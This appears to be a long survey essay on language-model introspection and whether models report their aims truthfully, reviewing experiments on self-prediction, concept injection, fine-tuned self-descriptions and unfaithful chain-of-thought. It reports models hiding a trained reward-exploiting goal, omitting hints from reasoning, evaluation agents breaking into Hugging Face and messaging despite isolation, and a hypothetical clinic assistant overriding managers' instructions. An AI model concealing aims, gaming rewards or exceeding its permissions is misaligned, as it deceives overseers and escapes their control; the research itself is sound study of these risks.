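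When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it didn't have one. They got better results when they had it write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. They count a correct answer as a minimal example of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the answer.

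Song and colleagues repeated this with four newer models from OpenAI and Google, at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked for sentences that were factual, crazy or neither, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Whatever the actual setting, every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence. Each model then judged the temperature used for its own sentences and for those of the other models, and did no better than chance with either.

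These models didn't meet even Comșa and Shanahan's standard, which requires an accurate report. If a later model could reliably judge its temperature from what it had just written, Comșa and Shanahan would call this introspection, but Song and colleagues would answer that anyone who read the text could do the same. The model would be like the person Bem described, who has to learn about herself from her own behavior.

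Song and colleagues' standard is more useful for deciding whether to ask a model about itself, since there is little point in asking if an outsider can find out just as easily. But it has the awkward consequence that if researchers discovered an easier way to examine a model, the model might no longer count as introspecting, although nothing in it had changed. It seems better to ask separately whether a report is grounded and whether an outsider could have learned the same thing as easily.

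### Predicting its own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. The researchers asked a model, for example, what the second character of its answer would be if it had to continue a list of animals. It had to predict this without first writing out any reasoning. They then gave it the list in a separate conversation and compared its answer with the prediction.

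Models did poorly without extra training. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, only slightly better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, with the correct answers. Its accuracy on new kinds of task rose to 49.4%.

The most important test compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, at 49.4% against 36.6%. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour barely helped, and its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

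Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from another model, with no questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions afterwards matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, so it wasn't just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier. The result is suggestive but not conclusive, because the same training could have shifted both its answers and its predictions without either depending on the other.

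One possible explanation is that the models internally work out what they would answer and then read off the property in question. This would resemble the transparency that Moran describes, in which a person answers a question about her attitude toward something by thinking about the thing itself. It would also explain why the models failed to predict the main character of a story or the sentiment of a film review they would write, since they couldn't work out a long text in advance.

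Even on short tasks, models did not always predict their own behavior better than other models did. For example, a model may abandon a correct answer to please a user who asks "Are you sure?" Llama predicted whether it would be swayed in ways like this with 74.5% accuracy, slightly below the 76.5% accuracy of GPT-4o's predictions about Llama.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model might predict itself best only because no other model in the comparison is similar enough to it. A woman's identical twin may predict her choices better than a stranger can, without access to her mind. So they compared models of varying similarity, including copies of the same model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

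They gave 21 openly available models pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical feature, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model's probabilities show directly which sentence it favours, and by how much:

ΔDirect = log *P*(first sentence) − log *P*(second sentence)

They also asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other (ΔMeta). If models introspect, a model's ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect more closely than it matches a near-twin's.

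Models usually judged the sentences correctly by both methods, but the two methods agreed only weakly (about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). More similar models predicted each other better, and a model had no advantage in predicting itself beyond what similarity explained. An experiment on choosing the next word also produced no evidence of introspection.

These studies are compatible, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not. This kind of self-knowledge may need training. But the objection about twins weakens the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, which are very different models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining models' internals, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but not universal or reliable.

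### Planting a concept

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested models by changing their internal states. For example, he recorded a model's activations as it prepared to respond to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that roughly represents bread. In an unrelated conversation, he told the model that he might inject a thought, added this list to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

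Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate, and it must be grounded, so that it would change if the state were different. The third condition, internality, requires the state to influence the description through the model's internal processing and not through text it has already written. This excludes the temperature test. The fourth is a metacognitive representation, meaning that the model must register that it is in the state before describing it. A model that outputs "bread" just because the injection makes that word likely would not meet this condition.

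Lindsey can't observe metacognitive representations directly, so he counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the concept, named it correctly, and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4.1, which along with Opus 4 performed best, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injecting concepts didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions more often, so a general bias towards "yes" can't easily explain the result.

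A report of an injected concept from this model is therefore good evidence that there was one, but the lack of a report is very weak evidence that there wasn't. If half the trials contained an injection and the model didn't correctly report one, the chance that there had been an injection would still be 44%. The figures also depend heavily on training. Versions trained to avoid refusing requests sometimes reported injections that hadn't happened, and models trained only to predict text, overall, correctly reported injections no more often than they gave false alarms.

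In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", a model denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." With "amphitheaters", it began to deny the injection, used the word mid-sentence, and only then reported that something was odd. The second case is a small-scale example of the epistemic retrospective thesis, because the model detected its state from what it had just written. Lindsey didn't count such cases as successes.

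Another of his experiments bears more directly on intention. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply and then asked whether the model had intended it. The model called it an accident, but it accepted the word as intentional when he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply.

The word in the output was the same each time, so the model couldn't have been judging from its output alone. This counts against a purely behavioural account of how it answers such questions. However, the injection may have made bread seem relevant to the conversation without giving the model any intention to mention it. People who accepted a switched photograph as their own choice could likewise give a reason for a choice they hadn't made.

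### Noticing that something is wrong

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports experiments that test detecting an injected concept separately from identifying it, with more than 61,000 injection trials on a Qwen model and 26,000 on a Llama model. The models could detect a disturbance without reliably identifying the concept, as a driver may hear that the engine sounds wrong without knowing why.

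*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection to a two-stage circuit. Some components respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other components that would otherwise make the model answer no. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. The circuit is more than a direct link between injected concepts and the word "yes", but it works more like an alarm than like Nichols and Stich's mechanism, which copies the content of a state.

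Models may also detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters usually denied that concepts had been injected earlier in the conversation. Its activations nevertheless showed clear signs of detection, which faded only in the last layers. When they gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9% of injections, up from 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Its answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts they had injected (1.05 bits, up from 0.61; perfect identification would give about 3.2).

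A denial may therefore reflect how a model has learned to talk about itself. The document didn't tell the model which concepts the researchers had injected or when, so it can't have supplied the answers. But the information about the concepts was still far from complete.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, examined a task that avoids yes-or-no questions. They showed an openly available model, OLMo 3 32B, nine short sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked which one it was. They also trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to estimate the answer from the model's activations.

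Early in training, the probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of training, the model was right 89.6% of the time and the probe 99.1%. When the disturbance was applied to a slightly later layer, the model was right only 37.7% of the time. Even before any training, when the model's connections were still random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time.

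A disturbance is evidently very easy to detect. By the end, the model could report its location, and these reports may well have been grounded, though Rubin and colleagues didn't show that the model used the same information as the probe. If introspection requires an advantage over outsiders, this might not count, because a simple probe did better. One could answer that the probe had special knowledge, since Rubin and colleagues trained it on 288 trials with the correct answers. In either case, a model's ability to find a disturbed sentence is weak evidence that it can report anything subtler about itself.

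### Changing a hidden state on purpose

Lindsey also asked models to write one sentence while thinking about an unrelated concept, such as aquariums. Their activations represented the concept more strongly than when he told them not to think about it. But he had named the concept, so the models didn't need to detect their own states to follow the instruction.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, made the task harder by using a method from neuroscience. In the original method, people try to enlarge a circle on a screen without knowing that its size depends on a particular pattern in their brain activity, and they gradually learn to produce that pattern. An earlier experiment on language models by Ji-An and colleagues let the models write new sentences, so a model could raise a "morality" score simply by writing about kindness.

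Aoki and colleagues removed this shortcut by requiring the model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score from 0 to 100 that a probe calculated from its activations. The score rewarded activations that looked positive in sentiment in one condition and negative in another. A third condition used random scores. The model never learned what the score measured, and an outsider who saw only the conversation couldn't have worked it out.

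If a model could control the hidden state, the probe's readings should have moved in opposite directions in the first two conditions. In the middle layer, with neutral sentences from film reviews, the readings rose in all three conditions. Across four models and three sets of sentences, Aoki and colleagues found some statistically significant effects, but these were small and inconsistent.

This is evidence against reliable control, but only indirect evidence against access. A woman may know that she is angry and still be unable to calm down. The probes were also right only 73.1% of the time on average when Aoki and colleagues tested them, so the models had to learn from noisy feedback. Still, the experiment shows how much apparent self-control can depend on being able to choose the words.

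### Training a report to depend on the state

Someone who is usually hungry by one o'clock may say he is hungry based only on the clock. He may be right, but he would have said the same if he had just eaten. Morris and Plunkett use the term "causal bypass" for the equivalent in language models, where a report matches a state because both are correlated with something else, and the state plays no part in producing the report.

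Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, looked for access to internal states by training models to report simple internal quantities, such as how active a single neuron was at a particular word. They first checked the reports on ordinary text. Then they overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running and checked whether the report changed to match. Together, the two checks can distinguish several explanations.

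| Correct about ordinary values | Correct about substituted values | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model infers the value from something else |
| No | Yes | The model detects anomalies but doesn't read its normal states |
| Yes | Yes | The report depends on the state |

Ordinary fine-tuning often produced the pattern in the top row, where the models reported natural values accurately but, for many neurons, didn't report the substituted ones. This was especially common for neurons in late layers at words far from the question. Tang and colleagues then substituted random values during training and rewarded the models for reporting those as well. The reports then followed the neuron's actual value much more closely. The training particularly helped with natural values in unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali for a model trained on English.

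The middle row of the table also describes a limit of concept injection. A model that detects an injected concept is detecting a substituted state, and it may be unable to report concepts that arise in the usual way. Lindsey acknowledges that injection is unnatural and that it is unclear how his results carry over to ordinary conditions. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) also compares such studies by their naturalness, among other features.

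In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) instead looked for mechanisms shared by a decision and the report of it. They trained a Qwen model to choose on behalf of fictional characters, each with five hidden preferences. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care a great deal about how noisy a washing machine is and very little about its price. The training examples showed the characters' choices but not their preferences. In separate conversations, the model had to state how heavily it weighed each feature.

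Early in training, the model's choices already fitted the hidden preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later, with no training in self-report, the correlation between reports and choices rose to 0.83. Atkinson and colleagues found that the preferences had moved to earlier layers. They suggest that the model could then pass them to its existing mechanisms for putting things into words.

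To test this, they trained 32 pairs of small add-on modules, each pair on a new character. One module in each pair used the early version of the model and reported inaccurately, and the other used the late version and reported accurately. They estimated how much each component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured the similarity between the two patterns, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no similarity. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate modules and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

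They also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and then tested the other task. Accurate modules needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover a given share of their full effect. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the similarity scores, because it came from changing the model.

The difference holds only between groups, since some accurate modules scored no higher than inaccurate ones. A low score therefore doesn't show that a report is wrong. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate module with a low score may be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer by an unrelated route. The two groups also came from different stages of training, and other effects of the longer training could explain part of the gap.

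### From a state to an aim

Concept injection tests whether a model can identify the content of a state, but not whether it can tell a goal from an idea it is merely processing. A model could correctly report that the concept of bread is active in its processing without trying to do anything about bread. Similarly, a person may be thinking about bread because they are going to buy some, because they have given it up, or because somebody has just mentioned it.

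Temperature is even less like an aim. It affects everything a model writes, much as tiredness affects everything a person says, and it isn't directed at any result. A model could therefore report its temperature perfectly without revealing what its answers were meant to achieve.

Correct predictions of behaviour don't reveal an aim either. Even Binder and colleagues' questions about whether a model would choose the option that brought in more money test only whether it can predict its choice. Ruth, who wants her patient to recover, and Vera, who wants him dead but always chooses actions that work against her aim, would both correctly predict that they will give him his medicine. A model might likewise know which option it would choose without knowing its aim in choosing it.

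The preferences that Atkinson and colleagues studied come closest to intentions, because they guide a whole series of choices. If a model weighs noise when choosing between two washing machines, its choice should change when both are equally quiet. Ward and colleagues identify intentions by this kind of change. However, each preference was one of five numbers made up by the researchers, and the model was choosing for someone else. An aim acquired in ordinary training might not have such a simple form.

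This also makes it difficult to train models to report their aims the way Tang and colleagues trained theirs to report neurons. That training worked for words in new positions but not for neurons or layers the model hadn't practised on, so each new state needed its own examples. To make examples for an aim, researchers would have to know which internal state corresponds to it and be able to replace that state with another, and if they could do that, they might no longer need to ask the model what its aim is.

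## Whether language models describe their aims correctly

Researchers can test a language model's account of its aims without finding those aims inside it. They train the model to have a tendency, using examples that never mention that tendency. Then they ask the model to describe itself and compare the description with its behavior.

### Tendencies that nobody named

Jan Betley and colleagues carried out the best-known experiments of this kind in 2025. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Betley's team fine-tuned models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour. The models could then report which tendency they had, although nothing in the examples described it.

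Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, used three of Betley's set-ups on openly available models. A model fine-tuned to prefer a gamble to a smaller guaranteed sum described itself correctly in every answer, and one fine-tuned to write insecure code did so in 85% of its answers. A third learned a game in which it had to get the user to say a particular word without using that word or revealing its aim. The researchers asked it which word it wanted the user to say, along with some less direct questions. Its answers fitted the word 66% of the time when it had trained on "ring" and 56% of the time when it had trained on "spring".

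The word game comes closest to testing intention, because the model has to steer a whole conversation towards one result. The models described themselves least accurately in this game.

Bozoukov and colleagues then looked for the change inside the model that produced these answers. They could reproduce nearly all of the self-description by adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the original model's activations. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that fine-tuning of this kind often amounts to adding a single vector. The vector may push the model towards risk in everything it writes. The model would then take a gamble when offered one and write "risk" when asked what it prefers, without drawing on any knowledge of how it chooses.

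Even if that is right, the answer is still useful. When the same cause produces a model's choices and its self-description, the self-description is good evidence about the choices until something changes one without the other. But it isn't evidence of a general ability, so a model that describes its risk-taking correctly may still describe its code incorrectly. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and a vector from one task produced correct self-descriptions in the other only 10% to 22% of the time.

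Describing tendencies that nobody meant to train is a harder test. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions. Such training can make a model produce insults, stereotypes and dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. The researchers measured how harmful the models were and asked them whether they were good or evil, honest or dishonest, and so on. They then fine-tuned the models again on correct versions of the same material and repeated both tests.

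The self-ratings mostly rose and fell with the harm, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across 15 models. One possible reason is that a model trained to give bad answers also gives bad answers about itself, so it calls itself dishonest for the same reason it gets the trivia wrong. As with the steering vector, the report would then be informative without coming from self-examination.

However, the models' self-ratings improved more than their behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of the trivia models fell from 0.71 to 0.43 after the second round of training, while their self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, since Vaugrante and colleagues scored only the worst of ten responses to each prompt. But the gap came mainly from the two smaller models, which remained fairly harmful but no longer described themselves that way. Anyone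 relying on these models' self-ratings would have been falsely reassured that the retraining had worked.

### Choosing a flat for Macbeth

Plunkett and colleagues wanted to know whether models could report more than a broad tendency. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice on the basis of five features. Macbeth chooses between flats, for example, and cares to some degree about their size and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight *w* between −100 and +100 for each feature. Each character picks the option with the higher total

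*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅,

where each *x* is the option's score on one feature. If Macbeth's weight for ceiling height is −60 and his weight for natural light is +20, he will turn down a bright flat with high ceilings for a gloomy one with low ceilings, other things being equal. Nobody could guess this from knowing what people usually like.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights behind those choices. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used these to estimate the weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to consider a choice and report only how heavily they were weighing each feature. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. For the original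 models, which hadn't been trained on the choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

The models never made a choice and reported weights in the same conversation, so they couldn't have worked out the weights by looking back at their choices. This counts against the idea that a model can learn about its preferences only from its visible behavior. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected, because fine-tuning on the choices might also have trained them to state the matching weights. Atkinson and colleagues later took up this question, using a similar design to look for mechanisms that choosing and reporting share.

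A further round of training on the correct weights for half the characters improved the models' reports. Their reports for the other half had correlations of 0.74 and 0.75 with the correct weights. The highest figure researchers have found for people is about 0.80. The training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had trained into the models, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. Those correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

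The result for the new characters is weaker evidence than it seems, because their preferences weren't random. A model that picks cereal for Jean Valjean probably relies on common sense about a poor man's priorities, and an outsider with the same common sense could guess at the weights. The extra training may also have partly taught the models to express preferences as numbers. Common sense doesn't help with guessing random weights, so the earlier experiments are much better evidence that a model can report something particular to itself.

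### A description of AI assistants in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether 12 models could predict their own existing tendencies. For example, they measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, in each of many academic subjects, and then asked the model to predict these rates. They did the same for nine tests of behaviour, including demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules during a task.

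To test whether a model's predictions were specifically about itself, the researchers asked it the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also checked how well other models' statements about themselves, and other models' behaviour, predicted that model's behaviour. The table gives average correlations with the model's measured behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

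| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from a description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
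| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's statements about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its statements about AI systems in general. When models were given the exact questions, their predictions matched their own behaviour only slightly better than they matched the behaviour of other models (0.27 against 0.25). Larger and newer models did no better at describing themselves, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

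On some tests there was little for a model to know about itself. Models mostly find the same academic subjects hard, so only about 4% of the reliable variation in the test of those subjects was specific to individual models. On some tests of rule-breaking, that share was as high as 97%, but the self-descriptions were still poor. Models did consistently give rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general on tests where a high rate is harmful.

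Plunkett and colleagues asked models to report weights, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A weight, such as Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings, affects every choice of that kind the model makes. A rate, such as how often the model would cave in, covers many separate conversations, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of the model represents it. A model could misjudge that rate and still know what it is doing, just as a man who has only lived in a quiet democracy could be wrong about whether he would resist a tyranny and still know what he is doing this afternoon. Blandfort and Pawar's study is strong evidence against trusting a model's account of how it would behave, but weaker evidence against trusting its account of what it is doing now.

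Models also make mistakes about much smaller hypothetical questions. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each predicted that an edit to a simple maths problem would not change their answer, but the edit changed it from 623 to 622.

The wording of the question also matters. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, fine-tuned a small Llama model to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The share of dishes that left out all five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when Agarwal asked the model to list ingredients that it would avoid and a traditional chef would use, it named on average only 0.16 of the five. A version trained with rewards instead of examples named 0.07.

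The untrained model had named 0.48. It hardly avoided these ingredients at all, so the drop after training can't be a loss of self-knowledge. Training probably made the model less likely to mention them in any context. The trained model was also much worse at saying that a professional chef would use them.

When Agarwal asked the model an easier question, which ingredients it would personally use, its answer correctly predicted whether it would include each banned ingredient 87.8% of the time. A guess based on how often it avoided each ingredient was right 77.4% of the time. So the model could predict its own behavior even though it couldn't state the rule it was following. People similarly follow rules of grammar that they often can't state. The study used one small model and one kind of task, but it shows that a model can have rules even if it gives a blank answer to "What are your rules?"

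### Explanations that leave out the cause

A model can also misdescribe something it did a moment ago. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarizes a study of the circuits inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the answer while the other worked out its last digit, and the model combined the results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the 1.

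Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but separately had to find its own way of doing them. Its account is a confabulation much like those of the stocking shoppers, wrong about the process but right about the aim, since the model was trying to add 36 and 59 and would have said so.

In one case from the same study, the model seems to misdescribe its aim as well. The researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate, and gave it a hint about the answer. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to it, and presented these steps as a calculation. If someone had asked what it was doing, "working out the cosine" would have been a poor description.

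Another result suggests that a model can have an aim before it acts on it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude activated possible rhymes such as "rabbit" before it began the second line, then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", and when they inserted the concept "green", it ended in "green". The plan therefore existed before the line and helped to shape it. If a planned rhyme counts as a simple intention, this contradicts the constitutive retrospective thesis.

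Most research on unfaithful explanations concerns reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that earlier models could follow a biasing cue in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. Later studies added a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favours answer B. If the model switches to B when the hint is added, the hint has presumably influenced it, and the researchers check the chain of thought for any mention of this influence.

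*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports results that Yanda Chen and colleagues obtained with this method in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints it had used, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. After further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases. Chua and Evans (2025) used a different test in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* and found that DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model that doesn't reason at length.

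Young repeated the experiment on 12 openly available reasoning models, with six kinds of hint and 498 questions. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's training predicted its rate better than its size did. So the low figures for two models in 2025 don't generalize to all reasoning models, and neither does a high figure for any single model.

These percentages also depend on how the cases are classified. In an earlier analysis, Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about what the user believed, two of the methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

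A simple keyword search also found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the answer learns much less about why the model gave it than someone who can read the reasoning.

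An omission is different from a false report, but it can still mislead. A student who looks at a neighbour's paper and then writes out a proof may believe every line of the proof, but if she says she got her answer from the proof, she has given the wrong reason. Similarly, a chain of thought that argues for B without mentioning the hint can lead readers to think the model got its answer from that argument, even if each step is correct.

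### Training a model to report truthfully

Since training improved the reports in Plunkett's experiment, developers might hope to train models to be truthful about more important aims than choosing a flat. Such training is needed because a model may not readily reveal its aims when asked. Anthropic describes a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the automated scoring system used in its training. It was reluctant to reveal this goal when they asked it directly, although they could find traces of the goal inside the model.

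Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that developers can't guarantee an AI system will be honest by rewarding the answers they judge to be correct. In their example, a system reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The developers want it to say what it believes, but they might get a system that works out which answer they would accept and gives that instead.

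Suppose the developers' judgments are always right during training. The two systems then give the same answers and earn the same rewards, so the feedback doesn't favour the honest one. Later, a wind gauge jams and shows no wind on a stormy day, and the developers don't notice. The honest system infers from other measurements that it is windy and says so. The other says it is calm, because the developers will believe that.

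Friedl and colleagues conclude that training a system only on feedback about its behaviour can't guarantee that it will be honest, even if the feedback contains no mistakes. The problem resembles that of the carers Ruth and Vera, whose opposite aims led to identical conduct. The theorem doesn't show how often such training would fail, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the inside of a model. It concerns what a system believes about the world, but the same reasoning applies to the system's own aims, which developers can't observe directly either.

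Another danger with questions about aims is that developers may wrongly think they know the answers. In the second round of Plunkett's experiment, the researchers used the weights they had tried to instil as the correct answers for training, rather than the slightly different weights the models actually used. They reasonably wanted to avoid rewarding the models for falling back on common-sense preferences. The choice did little harm, because they had checked that the two sets of weights were close and they scored the final reports against the weights the models actually used.

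Training a model to say "My aim is to help the user" often makes it harder for the developer to tell when the model has a different aim. If the model has learned to aim at whatever users rate highly, the training rewards a false report. It also makes that report more fluent and consistent, and so more believable, which removes one of the few signs that something is wrong.

Even accurate records of a model's behaviour can go out of date when the model is trained on them. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the rates in those records, but the fine-tuning also changed how they behaved, so their new self-descriptions partly described their earlier behaviour. One could measure the behaviour again and repeat the training, but each round might change the behaviour again. The improvement also didn't carry over to other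 kinds of behaviour or other ways of asking.

Sometimes the training has no effect. Agarwal added 20 examples, about 2% of his recipe data, in which the model correctly listed all five banned ingredients, but they didn't restore its ability to list them when he asked. More examples might have worked, but a model that learned to recite the list would be repeating a fact about itself, as a person repeats his blood group. If someone later trained it to use butter again, it might still say that it never uses butter.

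A model's reports about its aims are most likely to stay true if they change when the aims change. Tang and colleagues trained models to give such reports about single neurons, but nobody yet knows how to do this for the aims a model has in ordinary use. The closest case is the preferences in Plunkett's experiment, because researchers can set them at random and then check the model's reports against its choices.

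### Working out why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The following month METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answer keys.

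Either aim could have led to the same break-in, so METR couldn't have identified the motive from the break-in alone. But METR could also draw on what the agents had written. It reported that the agents had exchanged messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. The investigation covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together.

Messages like these have an advantage over answers to an investigator's questions, because an agent that misstated its aim to the others would have made it harder for them to help. The messages therefore had to be roughly right about the task in hand. But METR's wording is suitably cautious, because the studies of hints show that a model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced it, and a motive that explains the attack as a whole may not have been the motive of every agent that took part.

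Researchers could check the conclusion with an experiment based on Ward's test for intention. They would run the evaluation again in a sealed copy and tell the agents from the start exactly how the scorer worked. Agents that only wanted to understand the scorer would then have no reason to break in, while agents that wanted the answers still would. This is a better test than asking the agents afterwards, though they might take the extra information as a sign that someone was watching them.

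METR, not the agents, learned of the motive only afterwards. If METR's reading is right, the agents were already pursuing that aim during the attack and organized their work around it.

### When a system thinks again about its goals

Some people who work on AI safety argue that even an accurate description of a model's aims may soon become inaccurate. An agent working on a long project has to keep checking whether its current task serves the larger goal. If it learns that a client wants a report to win a contract, it can write a better one. The same habit could lead it to ask why it is doing what the client wants at all. A language model's highest goal is implicit in the dispositions that training produced, not stated in plain words inside the model, so an agent that reflects on those dispositions may reach a conclusion that neither it nor its developers expected. If it has lasting memory,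 it may keep acting on that conclusion.

One reply is that reflection doesn't usually remove a deep-seated drive. People can think about why they get thirsty, but they can't decide to stop being thirsty. Developers put enormous effort into training models to follow instructions, so this disposition may be equally hard to reason away. But hunger strikers still feel hungry, and they refuse food for a cause they adopted through reasoning. An agent could likewise keep its trained inclination to obey and still act against it. The argument is largely speculative, and it is unclear how far present models could change their aims in this way.

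Suppose an assistant handles appointments at a clinic and says sincerely that its aim is to follow the managers' instructions. Months later it reasons that the managers give instructions only so that patients get treated, and it ignores an instruction to cancel a patient's appointment. Whether its original report was false depends on what it would have done if the instruction had come on the first day.

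If it would have cancelled the appointment, the report was true, and the assistant later changed its aim. If it would have refused even then, it was already putting the patients first and only found this out later, as the epistemic retrospective thesis says. Perhaps nothing about the assistant on the first day settled which it would have done. Its later reasoning would then have completed a partly open aim, the kind of case that best fits the constitutive thesis.

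Researchers can keep a copy of a language model as it was on the first day, give it the instruction many times, and count how often it refuses, which would be impossible with a person. They would have to word the instruction carefully, because a long explanation of the patient's troubles might prompt the reflection whose absence they are testing.

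## When an agent's account of its aims can be relied on

A clinic manager can't go back to her receptionist's first day to find out what he intended then. She has to decide now whether to believe him, and what she should check depends on the kind of claim he has made.

One morning he promises to ring patients before he cancels their appointments. While moving names around on the screen, he says he is making room for an urgent case. Later he explains that he cancelled Mr Hale's appointment because Mr Hale had missed the last three.

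His promise commits him to future action. It is reliable if he controls whether the calls get made and usually does what he commits to. He doesn't need much insight into himself for this, since he can keep his word without knowing why he is so conscientious.

His remark about the urgent case describes a present state, so it needs to be based on that state. The manager needs to know whether he would have said something different if he had been clearing the afternoon to leave early.

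His explanation of the cancellation is about a past act, so she should check it against independent evidence. She can look up whether he also cancelled appointments for other patients who had missed three, and whether Mr Hale had complained about him the day before. A note in the file giving the same reason adds little if he wrote it after she started asking.

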